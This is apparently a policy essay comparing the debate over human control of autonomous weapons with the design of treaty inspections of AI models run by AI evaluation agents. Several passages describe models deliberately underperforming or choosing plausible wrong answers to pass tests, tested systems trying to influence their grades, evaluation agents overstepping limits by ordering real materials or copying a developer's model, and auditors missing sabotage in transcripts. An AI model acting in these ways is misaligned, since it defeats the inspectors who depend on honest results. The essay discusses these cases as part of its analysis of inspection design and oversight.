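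Vague terms are harder to evade, but also harder for a machine to apply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, notes that vagueness in the law of war leaves room for context and lets people contest a decision later. But a machine learning system needs precisely labelled examples, which may not exist. If an agreement banned models that give "substantial help" with biological weapons, the inspectorate would struggle to train an agent to recognise substantial help and to measure how often the agent was right.

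### Predictability

A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't judge beforehand whether using it is lawful. The December 2025 draft in Geneva therefore prohibited uses whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. Heyns expected autonomous weapons to be least predictable in the chaos of battle and when they meet other autonomous systems. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error while it works must make errors to learn. Heyns concedes that people are unpredictable too.

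Some unpredictability is desirable in inspection, because a developer that can guess the questions can train its model to do badly on them and hide what the model can do. But the inspectorate needs to predict how its own agents will behave. They should give the same grade to the same answer and stay within the computer systems they have permission to use.

An agent could also have effects outside the test. If its task is to find out how well a model plans laboratory work, it might order real materials to see whether a plan succeeds, or copy the developer's secret model to a faster computer. Running the test again would not undo either action, so the argument about weapons applies almost unchanged. Heyns's worry about machines that meet other machines also applies, because an evaluation agent's work consists of provoking another AI system, and that system may try to influence the grades it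 receives.

### Should rules govern results instead?

Some critics argue that if the aim is to protect civilians, rules should require fewer mistaken attacks rather than a person at any particular step.

The American research organisation CNA (2018) bases this argument on US military operations. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, where people deliberately fired at someone they mistook for an enemy. In Kunar province in 2011, a commander approved an attack on four girls who were cutting grass with metal sickles. The girls were on a ridge near a spot from which the enemy had attacked before, and soldiers thought they were digging and had a weapon.

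More time to look did not always help. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them, causing 23 civilian casualties. Analysts studying the video had told the drone crew there were children in the group, but the ground force deciding whether to attack never heard this.

Casualties fell after commanders began making decisions earlier. From 2009, they studied normal civilian life in an area before an operation and planned where to put their forces so that they would need fewer heavy weapons. According to CNA, this did not appear to harm the missions. CNA therefore recommends that the talks in Geneva concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks. If autonomous weapons turned out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, the law might even require armies to use them.

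Jensen reaches a similar position on legal grounds and quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

CNA's evidence shows that a person at the trigger is a poor safeguard, but not that a machine would be a better one, so CNA wants states to compare the two. CNA still calls human judgment essential and wants more of it in planning, policy and testing, so it disagrees with Asaro mostly about whether a person must also consider each use of force. If a machine were better, Asaro would let it advise a human, but CNA warns that such advice risks automation bias.

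An inspectorate could measure results more easily than an army can. It could take 100 models, secretly give 20 of them an ability that the agreement forbids, and see how many of those are found by people, by agents and by mixed teams. If agents working alone graded the models most accurately, it would be hard to defend a rule that a person must approve every grade.

Such a test can't fully reproduce what a developer determined to cheat would do, though. CNA describes a related problem with self-driving cars. A 2015 study found that they crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but didn't allow for people who broke them. Self-driving cars have improved a great deal since then, but an evaluation agent could still follow its protocol perfectly and miss a developer who cheats in a way the protocol doesn't cover.

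Measured accuracy is therefore a good reason to delegate grading, where the inspectorate can check the results. It is a weaker reason to delegate the search for hidden violations, because nobody knows how many there are.

### How the two settings differ

| | Autonomous weapons | Automated inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Seconds in air defence, hours or days for a planned strike | Usually days or weeks, unless a developer is about to release a model |
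| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a death | The inspectorate can withdraw a finding, but it can't take back a leaked secret |
| Repeating a step | Nobody can repeat the same attack to check it | Another team can rerun most tests if it has the same model and settings |
| Volume | In Iran, more than 1,000 targets in a day | Thousands of answers for each model, combined into a few scores |
| Who has control | The attacker controls the weapon, and the target has no say | The inspectorate runs the agent, the developer controls access, and governments decide the consequences |
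| Acting wrongly | Someone attacks civilians | The inspectorate makes a false accusation |
| Failing to act | An enemy target survives | A violation goes unnoticed, perhaps for years |

Most of these differences make human control easier in inspection. Sparrow expected armies to give up human approval of each shot eventually, because battles keep getting faster and a slow human becomes a disadvantage. An inspectorate isn't in combat, so its main reason to give up human approval would be to save money and labour, and it could choose to spend more instead.

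The volume of decisions is also a smaller problem for inspectors than for a careful army, which has to worry about every strike because any of them can kill someone. A single wrong grade among 10,000 changes a model's score by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so inspectors can ignore most individual grades and concentrate on errors that push many grades in the same direction, or on models that score close to the limit.

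Repeating a test is harder than the table suggests. The developer may have deleted the version the agents tested, or may have seen the questions and trained the next version on them. An inspectorate that relies on repeat tests therefore has to keep a reserve of unused questions and a secure copy of the model, which many developers would resist.

The last two rows matter most for deciding what people should do. The rules drafted in Geneva are mainly meant to prevent attacks that should not happen, because missing a target is a problem only for the attacking army. An inspectorate has to avoid both false accusations and missed violations, and human approval affects these two errors differently.

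Suppose agents examine 200 models in a year, and 4 of them break the agreement. The agents catch 3 of the 4. They also wrongly accuse 2 percent of the other 196, which is about 4 models, so more than half of their 7 accusations are false. Inspectors then review all 7 and dismiss 3 of the false ones, leaving 3 correct accusations and 1 false one. But the fourth violation is still undetected, because the inspectors only looked at models the agents had accused. They could find it only by re-examining some of the 193 models the agents had cleared.

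A rule that a human must approve every accusation would therefore protect developers and their governments but would not help catch violations. It could make detection worse if inspectors dismissed a true accusation.

Someone also has to decide whether a missed violation or a false accusation is worse. The designers of Matthias's cancer program accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. In an inspectorate, governments should negotiate this balance rather than leave it to the programmers, because a country with many AI developers will worry more about false accusations and a country with none will worry more about missed violations.

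### Will governments believe the finding?

An inspectorate probably could not enforce anything by itself, so its accusations would matter only if governments believed them. This reason for human judgment has no real equivalent in the weapons debate, because a commander doesn't need the enemy to agree that an attack was justified.

The best argument for human control of inspection comes from Asaro's account of courts. Asaro says due process includes the right to question a rule, to question whether it fits the case, and to appeal to human understanding, and writes that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Heyns likewise notes that legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence. Both were writing about individuals, and a state doesn't have human rights, but an accused state may still have a good answer. For example, the inspection agents may have tested a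 prototype that had a broken safety filter and was never released. A human inspector can listen to this answer, ask questions and explain why it does or doesn't change the finding. An agent might assess the answer just as well, but the government could then complain that no human had heard its case.

Governments that expect criticism have an interest in disputing the procedure, since that is often easier than disputing the facts. Such a government would probably use any opportunity to do so, as Russia did with the GGE's rules of procedure.

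On the other hand, human inspectors have not always inspired confidence. Iraq accused the UN's weapons inspectors of spying for the United States in the 1990s, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop. Inspectors have nationalities and careers, and they can be bribed or threatened. Experts from rival countries can watch an AI agent work and then rerun it on the same data. If they get the same score, it is hard to claim that an inspector made it up.

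However, if a company in a rival country trained the agent, the accused government could claim that the company had biased it, and this would be hard to disprove. One remedy might be to have agents from several countries grade the same answers, although models from different companies can share the same mistakes.

A government that has broken the agreement will probably reject the finding no matter who signs it. The inspectorate mainly has to convince governments that haven't taken a side. Those governments have reason to want a test that their own experts can repeat to check the score. They also have reason to want a person to hear the accused state's case, because a score doesn't show whether that state had a good explanation.

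The evidence for these claims is thin, because no inspectorate has yet accused a state on the basis of tests run by AI agents. Researchers could show diplomats versions of one accusation that differ only in who ran the tests and who signed the report, and ask how much they would trust each one. I suspect a signature alone would add little. A hearing helps the accused state only if the inspector can dismiss the charge, and other governments will be more likely to believe the inspector can do so if inspectors have sometimes overruled the agents.

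## How do other treaties and laws reserve decisions for people?

Other treaties and laws mostly name a particular act and say who must do it. Under the nuclear test ban, human analysts review a list of events that software has compiled, and governments judge whether an event was a bomb. Chemical weapons inspectors report facts, and a council of states considers whether anyone broke the rules. A European law will require two people to check a face match before anyone acts on it. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks instead tried to describe how good human control must be over a whole military operation.

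The main reason these rules exist and a treaty on autonomous weapons doesn't is probably that they require governments to give up much less. Naming an act also makes a rule easier to write and to check.

### Earthquakes and bombs

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, are not listed as ratifiers in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, already operates the monitoring network, which had 293 certified stations at the end of 2025. The stations detect vibrations in the ground and sound in the sea and air, and they sample the air for radioactive material.

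The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty's Protocol (CTBTO, 2023) requires the centre to apply "automatic processing methods and interactive human analysis" to them. The centre gives the results to every state party, but the states remain responsible for "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event".

For vibrations and sound, the work goes through five stages, the first four of which come from CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*:

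1. Software produces three successive lists of events within six hours, each with more data than the last. No person intervenes.
2. Analysts review every event on the third list. They discard false events, correct locations, and search the recordings for events that the software missed.
3. The centre publishes the results in a daily Reviewed Event Bulletin.
4. Software screens out events that look natural, for example because they happened deeper than anyone could place a bomb.
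5. Governments examine whatever interests them, with access to all the raw data.

The screening in the fourth stage typically leaves most events unsettled. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham give a typical distribution in which it screens out 32 percent of events as natural or otherwise non-nuclear, 14 percent don't meet the criteria for screening out, and 54 percent are too small to consider or lack enough data.

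According to an American analysis of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the centre's conclusions about what caused an event are not authoritative, and only states may carry out the last stage, judging compliance.

### How much do the analysts change?

Analysts reject about 43 percent of the events on the last automatic list as false, according to Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues in *The Iterative Processing Framework*. Analysts also added 167,966 events between January 2010 and November 2022, according to Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023) in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*. That is about 36 a day, or 27 percent of the events in the analysts' bulletin. The share was 36 percent when Wang and colleagues used a different method to match the automatic list to the bulletin.

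A newer estimate is lower. Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* that searching the recordings adds about 17 percent of the events in the final Reviewed Event Bulletin. The final bulletin has stricter entry rules than the one Wang and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference, since most added events are small.

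If the software lists 100 events, the analysts throw out about 43, keep 57 and add roughly 21 more, which makes a bulletin of 78. These numbers are only rough because they combine figures from different years.

Analysts often have to correct the events they keep, too. In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues counted corrections to individual signals in 2023. Analysts changed the wave-type label in about 33 percent of cases and moved the arrival time by more than two seconds in about 26 percent.

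Wang and colleagues describe one example in detail. Eight seismic stations picked up a magnitude 4.4 earthquake off the coast of Chile. The software put it on its first list but had labelled the wave correctly at only one station. The event disappeared from the second and third lists, and an analyst put it back.

These analysts clearly do more than approve the software's output. They work from the original recordings, so they have the independent evidence that the Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked, and producing the bulletin takes about two days rather than a minute.

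The human list can leave out more real events than the automatic one. Tibi and colleagues compared several lists for two weeks in May 2010 with a much fuller one that an expert had compiled, containing 11,378 events. The analysts' bulletin missed 9,802 real events. Some of the events that analysts reject may therefore be real but too poorly recorded to qualify. The bulletin had no false events, but this is partly because the expert's list included everything in it. An experimental automatic system found more real events than the bulletin contained, though about one in ten of its entries was false.

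The software keeps improving. In 2018 the centre began using a machine learning system called NET-VISA to point analysts to events they might have missed. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues report in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that the analysts' bulletin then grew by 4.6 percent, or about seven events a day. In 2025 a working group of the treaty's signatories approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for human review. An experimental tool described in *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* caught over 72 percent of the false events on the first automatic list and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the valid ones.

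Nobody had to renegotiate the treaty to bring in NET-VISA, because the Protocol names human analysis as a step and leaves the choice of software open. But this brief wording is also a weakness, because it does not require analysts to look at every event. They do so because it is the centre's practice, and the treaty leaves such procedures to an operational manual. If software one day made hardly any mistakes, states might let analysts merely glance at the list, and the words "interactive human analysis" would not clearly forbid it.

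The rule about final judgments also names governments rather than people, so a government could let its own AI system decide that an event was a nuclear test without violating the Protocol.

### Chemical weapons inspectors report facts

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its annex on verification defines an inspector as "an individual" whom the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has designated. An AI agent could not be an inspector under that definition, although inspectors may use instruments that monitor a site continuously.

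On site, inspectors may examine records and interview staff in the presence of the inspected state's representatives. They may also ask for samples, which the state's own people normally take while the inspectors watch. If a sample leaves the site for analysis, at least two approved laboratories must test it.

The inspectors must write a "factual, final report" within ten days of the inspection, containing only facts relevant to compliance. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations, and the inspected state may add comments. If the facts suggest a breach, the head of the OPCW informs the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another, after which the Council must address "whether any non-compliance has occurred". The conference of all the parties can then restrict a state's rights or recommend collective measures.

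The test ban treaty has similar rules for on-site inspections, which can start only once the treaty is in force. Under the text on the CTBTO website, no citizen of the accusing or the accused state may be on the inspection team. The team reports its "factual findings", and the accused state gets 48 hours to comment on the draft. A council of states then reviews the report. Nuclear safeguards separate findings from decisions in much the same way.

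Chemical attacks in Syria strained this separation. In June 2018 the parties to the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons there, not just determine whether they had been used. In their first report, in April 2020, the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, but said they had no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. A year later the parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

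Formally, the inspectorate stated facts and the states decided. In practice, a report that names an air force leaves little doubt about compliance, so the states mainly had to decide how to respond. Their decision, made four years after the attacks, still mattered because every government had to defend its vote.

### Two people for one face

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a railway station's cameras with a database of wanted people. It doesn't cover a phone that checks its owner's face.

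The European Commission's *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on such a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. An introductory passage of the Act, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls this an "enhanced human oversight requirement". The passage also allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and accepts an automatic log as a record of their checks.

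A second check can help a lot if it is separate from the first. If a system produces ten false matches a day and each reviewer wrongly confirms one in five, a single reviewer would let through two a day. Requiring confirmation from two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would reduce that to two every five days. If both looked at the same blurred picture, they would often make the same mistake, and the second reviewer would add much less. The article requires separate checks, but it does not require the reviewers to use different evidence.

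The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, according to the full text on activeMind.legal. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems, so the rule might not cover many of the cases that people worry about most.

The article also doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes. The article will now apply to this group of systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

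The two-person rule is the last paragraph of an article that is otherwise rather like the Geneva text. The first paragraph requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Another lists what an overseer should be able to do, including disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system. European legislators thus made a general standard of human control legally binding, and required a specific action where they thought the general standard was not enough.

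### One sentence on nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

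Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identifies the sentence on this point as the notable addition to the American account, which otherwise largely repeated the one from the presidents' meeting the year before.

The sentence is a political statement, not a treaty. It gives neither country a way to check what the other does, and it doesn't define "control" or "decision". Suppose warning software reports forty incoming missiles and recommends one of three responses, and a president with six minutes to decide approves it. A human has made the decision, but the software supplied both the evidence and the options, and the president had no more chance to question them than the Patriot crew had to question its radar display.

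The sentence also leaves unclear whether a leader may order a retaliation in advance and let a machine judge when the conditions are met. One could argue that the leader made the decision by giving the order, as a commander does by launching a Harpy, or that the machine made the decisive judgment about when to retaliate.

The United States had earlier set itself a more detailed standard. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That would cover at least some of the warning and planning that come before the decision, whereas the joint sentence mentions only the decision itself.

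### Did naming an act make agreement easier?

The table compares these rules with the text that came out of the Geneva talks in September 2026.

| Rule | What people or governments must do | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban data centre | Analysts review the data, and governments judge what an event was | How thorough the analysis must be | Adopted in 1996, not in force; the centre operates provisionally |
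| Chemical weapons inspections | Inspectors report facts, and states decide on compliance | How far a factual report may go in naming a culprit | Binding since 1997 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | How long they must spend and what evidence they need | Binding from December 2027, with exceptions |
| US and Chinese statement | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control and as the decision | Political statement |
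| CCW talks | People exercise control and judgment over the use of a weapon | How much control, by whom and at which stage | Not binding |

A rule that names the act a person must perform has advantages for negotiators. An auditor can check a log to see whether two people confirmed a match, but would have trouble judging whether a commander's control suited the context. A government can also estimate in advance what the rule will cost. Requiring two checks per match means hiring more staff, while the cost of "context-appropriate" control is hard to predict until a court or another government interprets the term. Negotiators also don't have to agree about the rest of the process. States that disagreed about how far to trust seismic software could still agree that analysts should check its results.

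Disputes about meaning remain, however, but they shift to what counts as the act. A security company might stop someone because of a face match and a guard's tip, then argue that it didn't act "on the basis of" the match. Roff and Moyes's demand for a human judgment in every attack has the same weakness, because it depends on what counts as one attack.

There is also good evidence that whether a rule is vague or precise doesn't decide whether states accept it. The AI Act contains a binding but vague rule about the quality of control, and the Geneva group adopted its own vague description of control by consensus, as long as it created no duties. Precision didn't help the campaigners in Geneva who wanted a person to choose or confirm every target. Their demand specified an act as clearly as Article 14(5) does, but it would have restricted weapons that several armed forces already use.

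The nuclear sentence supports the same conclusion. In a statement with China, the United States accepted the words "human control", which had caused so much trouble in Geneva, but it preferred weaker language for conventional weapons. The most likely reason is that neither president had to give up anything to agree to the nuclear sentence. Leaders already want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. A machine that could start a nuclear war on its own would threaten its owner as well as the enemy, whereas a drone that picks its own targets offers its owner an advantage in battle.

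The other rules also fit the interests of those who accepted them. Governments that joined the test ban and the chemical weapons treaty kept the power to judge compliance, which few would have handed to an international body. EU members share courts and usually make laws by majority vote, so a single objector couldn't have blocked Article 14, whereas any party could block a decision in Geneva. EU members that wanted more freedom for their police got an exception.

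The stakes and the parties therefore seem to explain more of the difference than the drafting does. Four examples can't prove this, especially since all four are rules that somebody agreed to. A fair comparison would also have to include failed attempts to name an act, which are less well documented.

The next two years of talks in Geneva could provide a better test, because the September text already has a fairly specific rule on mission changes. If the United States and Russia accept that rule in a binding protocol but still reject a general duty of control, that would be good evidence that naming the specific act matters. If they reject both, the wording probably isn't the main problem.

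## Which evaluation tasks should inspectors perform, approve or delegate?

Inspectors should choose what to test, establish which model they are testing and write the finding themselves. They should approve the test questions, unplanned changes to the tests and the explanation of any strange result. They can delegate running the tests, grading questions that have known answers, and most of the reading. Two people could manage this work, but other governments will want proof that the inspectors reviewed what they approved.

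### An invented inspection

The numbers in this example are made up. A treaty forbids developers to release a model that scores more than 50 percent on a test of a dangerous capability, in this case working out why laboratory work on a virus failed. The test has 200 tasks, each with a known answer. Agents give the model 100 attempts at each task, which produces 20,000 transcripts. The agents then grade the answers and report a score of 49 percent. Two inspectors have four weeks, or 320 working hours between them.

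This volume of runs is realistic. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, compiled 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks.

The model's score of 49 percent allows the developer to release it. But if a broken tool caused just over 200 of the transcripts, or 1 percent, to record failures at tasks the model could otherwise have solved, the true score is above the limit and the inspectors are about to clear a model that the treaty bans.

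### The weapons measures in inspection terms

Most of the measures in the December 2025 draft from Geneva have a fairly obvious counterpart.

| Measure for weapons | In the invented inspection | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and duration | The agents work on one isolated computer system for 14 days | Yes |
| Limit on the number of attacks | A maximum number of runs | Only with a minimum as well |
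| No significant change to the mission without a person | No change to the test plan without an inspector | Yes, if the plan lists some permitted changes |
| Someone can switch the weapon off, and/or it stops itself | An inspector can pause the agents at any time | Yes, more easily than for weapons |
| A human assesses the legal obligations | An inspector works out which treaty questions the results bear on | Yes, better than for weapons |
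| People can anticipate the effects | Inspectors know what the agents may do, but not what the tests will show | In part |
| Attacks on military objects only | Tests on declared models only | Badly, because a violation may be in an undeclared model |

The limit on the number of evaluation runs needs a minimum because fewer runs produce weaker evidence, whereas a weapon that attacks less often does less harm. A low maximum would benefit a developer with something to hide.

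The rule on changes is the most useful to borrow, but it needs some adjustment. Suppose the agents notice on the third day that the model does much better when it can run its own code. A good evaluator would follow this up at once. The plan can therefore permit certain changes in advance, such as extra time, new wording or any tool on an approved list. Dropping a task or retraining the model would need an inspector's approval. The Geneva draft used the word "significantly" to separate the two kinds of change, but a list is easier to apply.

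Pausing an evaluation causes little disruption, so there is no reason to accept a timer in place of a person, as the weapons draft did. However, stopping early can distort the result. For example, stopping the tests when the score happens to dip below 50 would favour the developer. The inspectorate should therefore keep all results up to that point and record the reason for stopping. The developer may ask for a pause but shouldn't be able to order one.

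The legal assessment is easier than for weapons because inspectors make it after they have seen the evidence, not in advance.

Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should also review major modifications to weapons, and evaluation agents need similar reviews. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that practitioners wanted to know whether an agent's attack scenarios were up to date, whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive, and whether the agent that detected failures was reliable. It recommends tracking versions of the auditing agents and their prompts, and evaluating them periodically. In the invented inspection, a new version of the grading agent in the second week would count as a change to the test plan.

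Traceability is also worth keeping, although the states dropped the word in September. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) linked traceability, predictability, reliability and explainability to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. An inspectorate has a more practical reason to keep it, because an accused government will want to trace the score back to individual grades, and each grade to a transcript and a version of the agent.

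### Who does each step

| Step | Assignment | Reason | Best case for a different assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Perform | The choice determines what the treaty limit means in practice | Agents think of more scenarios, and developers could learn two people's habits |
| Confirming the model | Perform; software compares the files | Someone has to question staff and notice what is missing | Agents can search far more company records |
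| Writing the tasks | Approve | Impossible tasks lower the score | Everyone who sees the tasks could leak them |
| Drawing out the full ability | Approve | Someone must decide when the agents have tried hard enough | Each approval delays agents that could try hundreds of set-ups |
| Running the tests | Delegate | The work is routine | A person watching might notice tampering |
| Grading against a known answer | Delegate | Agents do it well, and people can check a sample | Near the limit, a few errors decide the result |
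| Grading open-ended work | Approve | Agents are less reliable without a reference answer | Experts are scarce and disagree with each other |
| Reading transcripts | Delegate all but a sample | Two people can't read 20,000 | Agents miss subtle cheating |
| Explaining strange results | Approve | A wrong explanation could lead someone to discard valid results | An inspector may understand the cause less well than the agent |
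| Writing the technical finding | Perform | Someone has to defend it before governments | An agent's draft may be clearer and more complete |
| Determining compliance | States decide | It is a legal and political judgment | States protect their allies, so an expert body might be fairer |

Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors confirm the model by watching the evaluations alongside the main researchers. They note that giving inspectors enough access to be sure of the model conflicts with keeping it secure. This is an argument for using agents, because the inspectorate can erase an agent's memory before it leaves the site. I would still give the task to people, since it depends so much on talking to employees, but agents could do the searches that expose the most secrets.

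Drawing out a model's full ability is the hardest step to assign. Scher and Thiergart would like evaluators to prove that they have done enough even if the model is deliberately underperforming, but warn that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. An inspector's approval means only that someone has compared what the agents tried with what a determined user might try and judged it sufficient, which falls short of that proof.

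The case for delegating grading is stronger. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, and used an AI auditor to grade all 396 runs. The researchers fixed the grading rules beforehand and told the auditor to treat the tested agent's report as unverified claims. When the records weren't enough to judge a claim, the auditor recalculated the results from the raw outputs. Human graders then scored every run without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's agreement with people on whether a run had reproduced the claim had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of successful runs that the auditor found with the share of its reported successes that people confirmed. If the two shares were equal, the auditor missed 18% of the runs that people counted as successful, and people rejected 18% of the successes it reported. This level of agreement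 is good enough for sorting runs but not for deciding a close case.

*UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, offers a sensible way to divide the reading of test runs between people and an agent. After each batch of tests, people read some of the runs and add rules for any new kind of failure, which takes one person about a day. An agent then checks the runs against a list of 13 items. A flagged score is untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the verdict, because the model may have tried to cheat and failed. An inspectorate that followed this practice would waste less time on false alarms.

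People should write the finding, because a reviewer who starts from an agent's draft will tend to check the agent's argument rather than the evidence. Both inspectors could write down their conclusions before reading the agents' conclusions, and then let the agents criticise the text. They should do this whether a model passes or fails, because if people checked only the accusations, they would not find the violations that the agents missed.

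### Would human steps make inspections worse?

Requiring human steps might make an inspection both slower and less accurate. If the agents request 40 changes, and testing stops for three hours while an inspector considers each one, the approvals take up five days of a 14-day inspection. The developer may be waiting to release the model, and governments will not tolerate long delays.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. That would put the average combination at about the 36th percentile for the better party working alone.

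An inspector can easily make good grades worse by overruling the agents. Suppose agents grade 95 percent of answers correctly, an inspector who spends six minutes on each answer grades 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the inspector rereads 299 answers and overrules the agents whenever they disagree, he or she will correct about 13 grades and change about 28 from right to wrong.

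Critics could reasonably conclude that the inspectorate should remove people from any step where agents do better alone. I accept this for grading against a known answer. When an inspector disagrees with an agent on such grades, the inspector should have a colleague recheck the disagreements and use them to judge whether the whole batch is reliable, rather than change individual grades.

The evidence is weaker for the other steps. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments varied a lot, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use. The experiments probably involved few people who were trying to mislead the AI, whereas an inspectorate has to expect such attempts.

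In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. That the division of labour caused the improvement is only a hypothesis, because the studies differed in other ways too. If it is right, "approve" is the riskiest of the three assignments, because a person and an agent then work on the same task, whereas performing some steps and delegating others divides the labour. An inspectorate should therefore keep the number of approvals small and drop any that its own trials show to be harmful.

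### How many transcripts should inspectors read?

At six minutes a transcript, reading all 20,000 would take 2,000 hours, or 25 weeks for two full-time inspectors. They have four weeks, so they need a sample.

Suppose a share *p* of the transcripts is faulty. A transcript picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such transcripts are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of meeting at least one faulty transcript is therefore:

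1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95 percent chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln (1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.01, that is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Faulty share | Faulty transcripts among 20,000 | Sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600 | 99 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 200 | 299 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 | 300 hours |

Dividing 3 by the share of faulty transcripts gives the approximate sample size needed. The formula slightly overstates the number needed when the sample is a large part of the full set, so about 2,780 transcripts would be enough for the last row.

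The number of transcripts inspectors need to check depends on how close the score is to the limit. At 47 percent, about 600 answers would have to be wrongly marked as failures to hide a breach, so a sample of 99 transcripts is enough. At 49 percent, inspectors need 299. At 49.9 percent, about 20 faulty transcripts could change the result, and looking for them would take almost all of the inspectors' 320 hours.

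Some faults are much more common. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes how the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused roughly 30 percent of its tasks. Anyone who spent an hour reading ten of that model's transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 97 percent chance of seeing a refusal.

If 1 percent or more of all the transcripts were faulty, a sample of 299 would contain no faulty ones at most one time in twenty. Even if inspectors find no faults in the sample, some of the other transcripts could still be faulty.

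The formula also works only for faults that should hardly ever happen, such as a broken tool or a tampered record, and ordinary grading mistakes are too common for it. If the agents misgrade 7 percent of answers, inspectors who check a sample of 299 can estimate the effect on the score only to within about three percentage points either way. Even with 2,995 transcripts, the uncertainty would be almost one point, so inspectors might have to report that a score of 49 is too close to call.

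### Clusters and errors that nobody recognises

The calculation assumes that inspectors pick each transcript separately from the whole collection. They will be tempted to pick many transcripts of the same task instead, because each new task takes time to understand, so reading 100 attempts at one task is quicker than reading one attempt at each of 100 tasks.

Suppose the 200 faulty transcripts are all the attempts at two tasks whose software didn't work. An inspector who reads 299 transcripts picked at random from the whole collection still has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty transcript. If the inspector instead picks three tasks at random and reads all 300 attempts at them, the work takes the same number of hours but the chance is only 3 percent.

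A random sample can miss a small cluster too. If only one task is broken, there is about a 22 percent chance that none of the 299 transcripts will come from it. In a typical sample, about 45 of the 200 tasks would have no transcript. Reading one transcript from each of those tasks would take another four and a half hours and would catch any task that had failed completely. I think this is the best use of extra time in the inspection.

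Recognising an error is a harder problem. If the inspector notices only half of the faulty transcripts they read, the share of transcripts with a fault they would notice falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Their chance of finding a fault in 299 transcripts drops from 95 to 78 percent, and they would have to read 598 to get back to 95 percent. If a model deliberately chooses plausible wrong answers, its transcripts may look normal, and the inspector would then have almost no chance of noticing a fault even after reading all 20,000.

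*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that auditors, including people with AI help, often missed sabotage. Inspectors therefore need evidence beyond the transcripts, such as staff interviews or tests of the same model after extra training that makes it harder to underperform.

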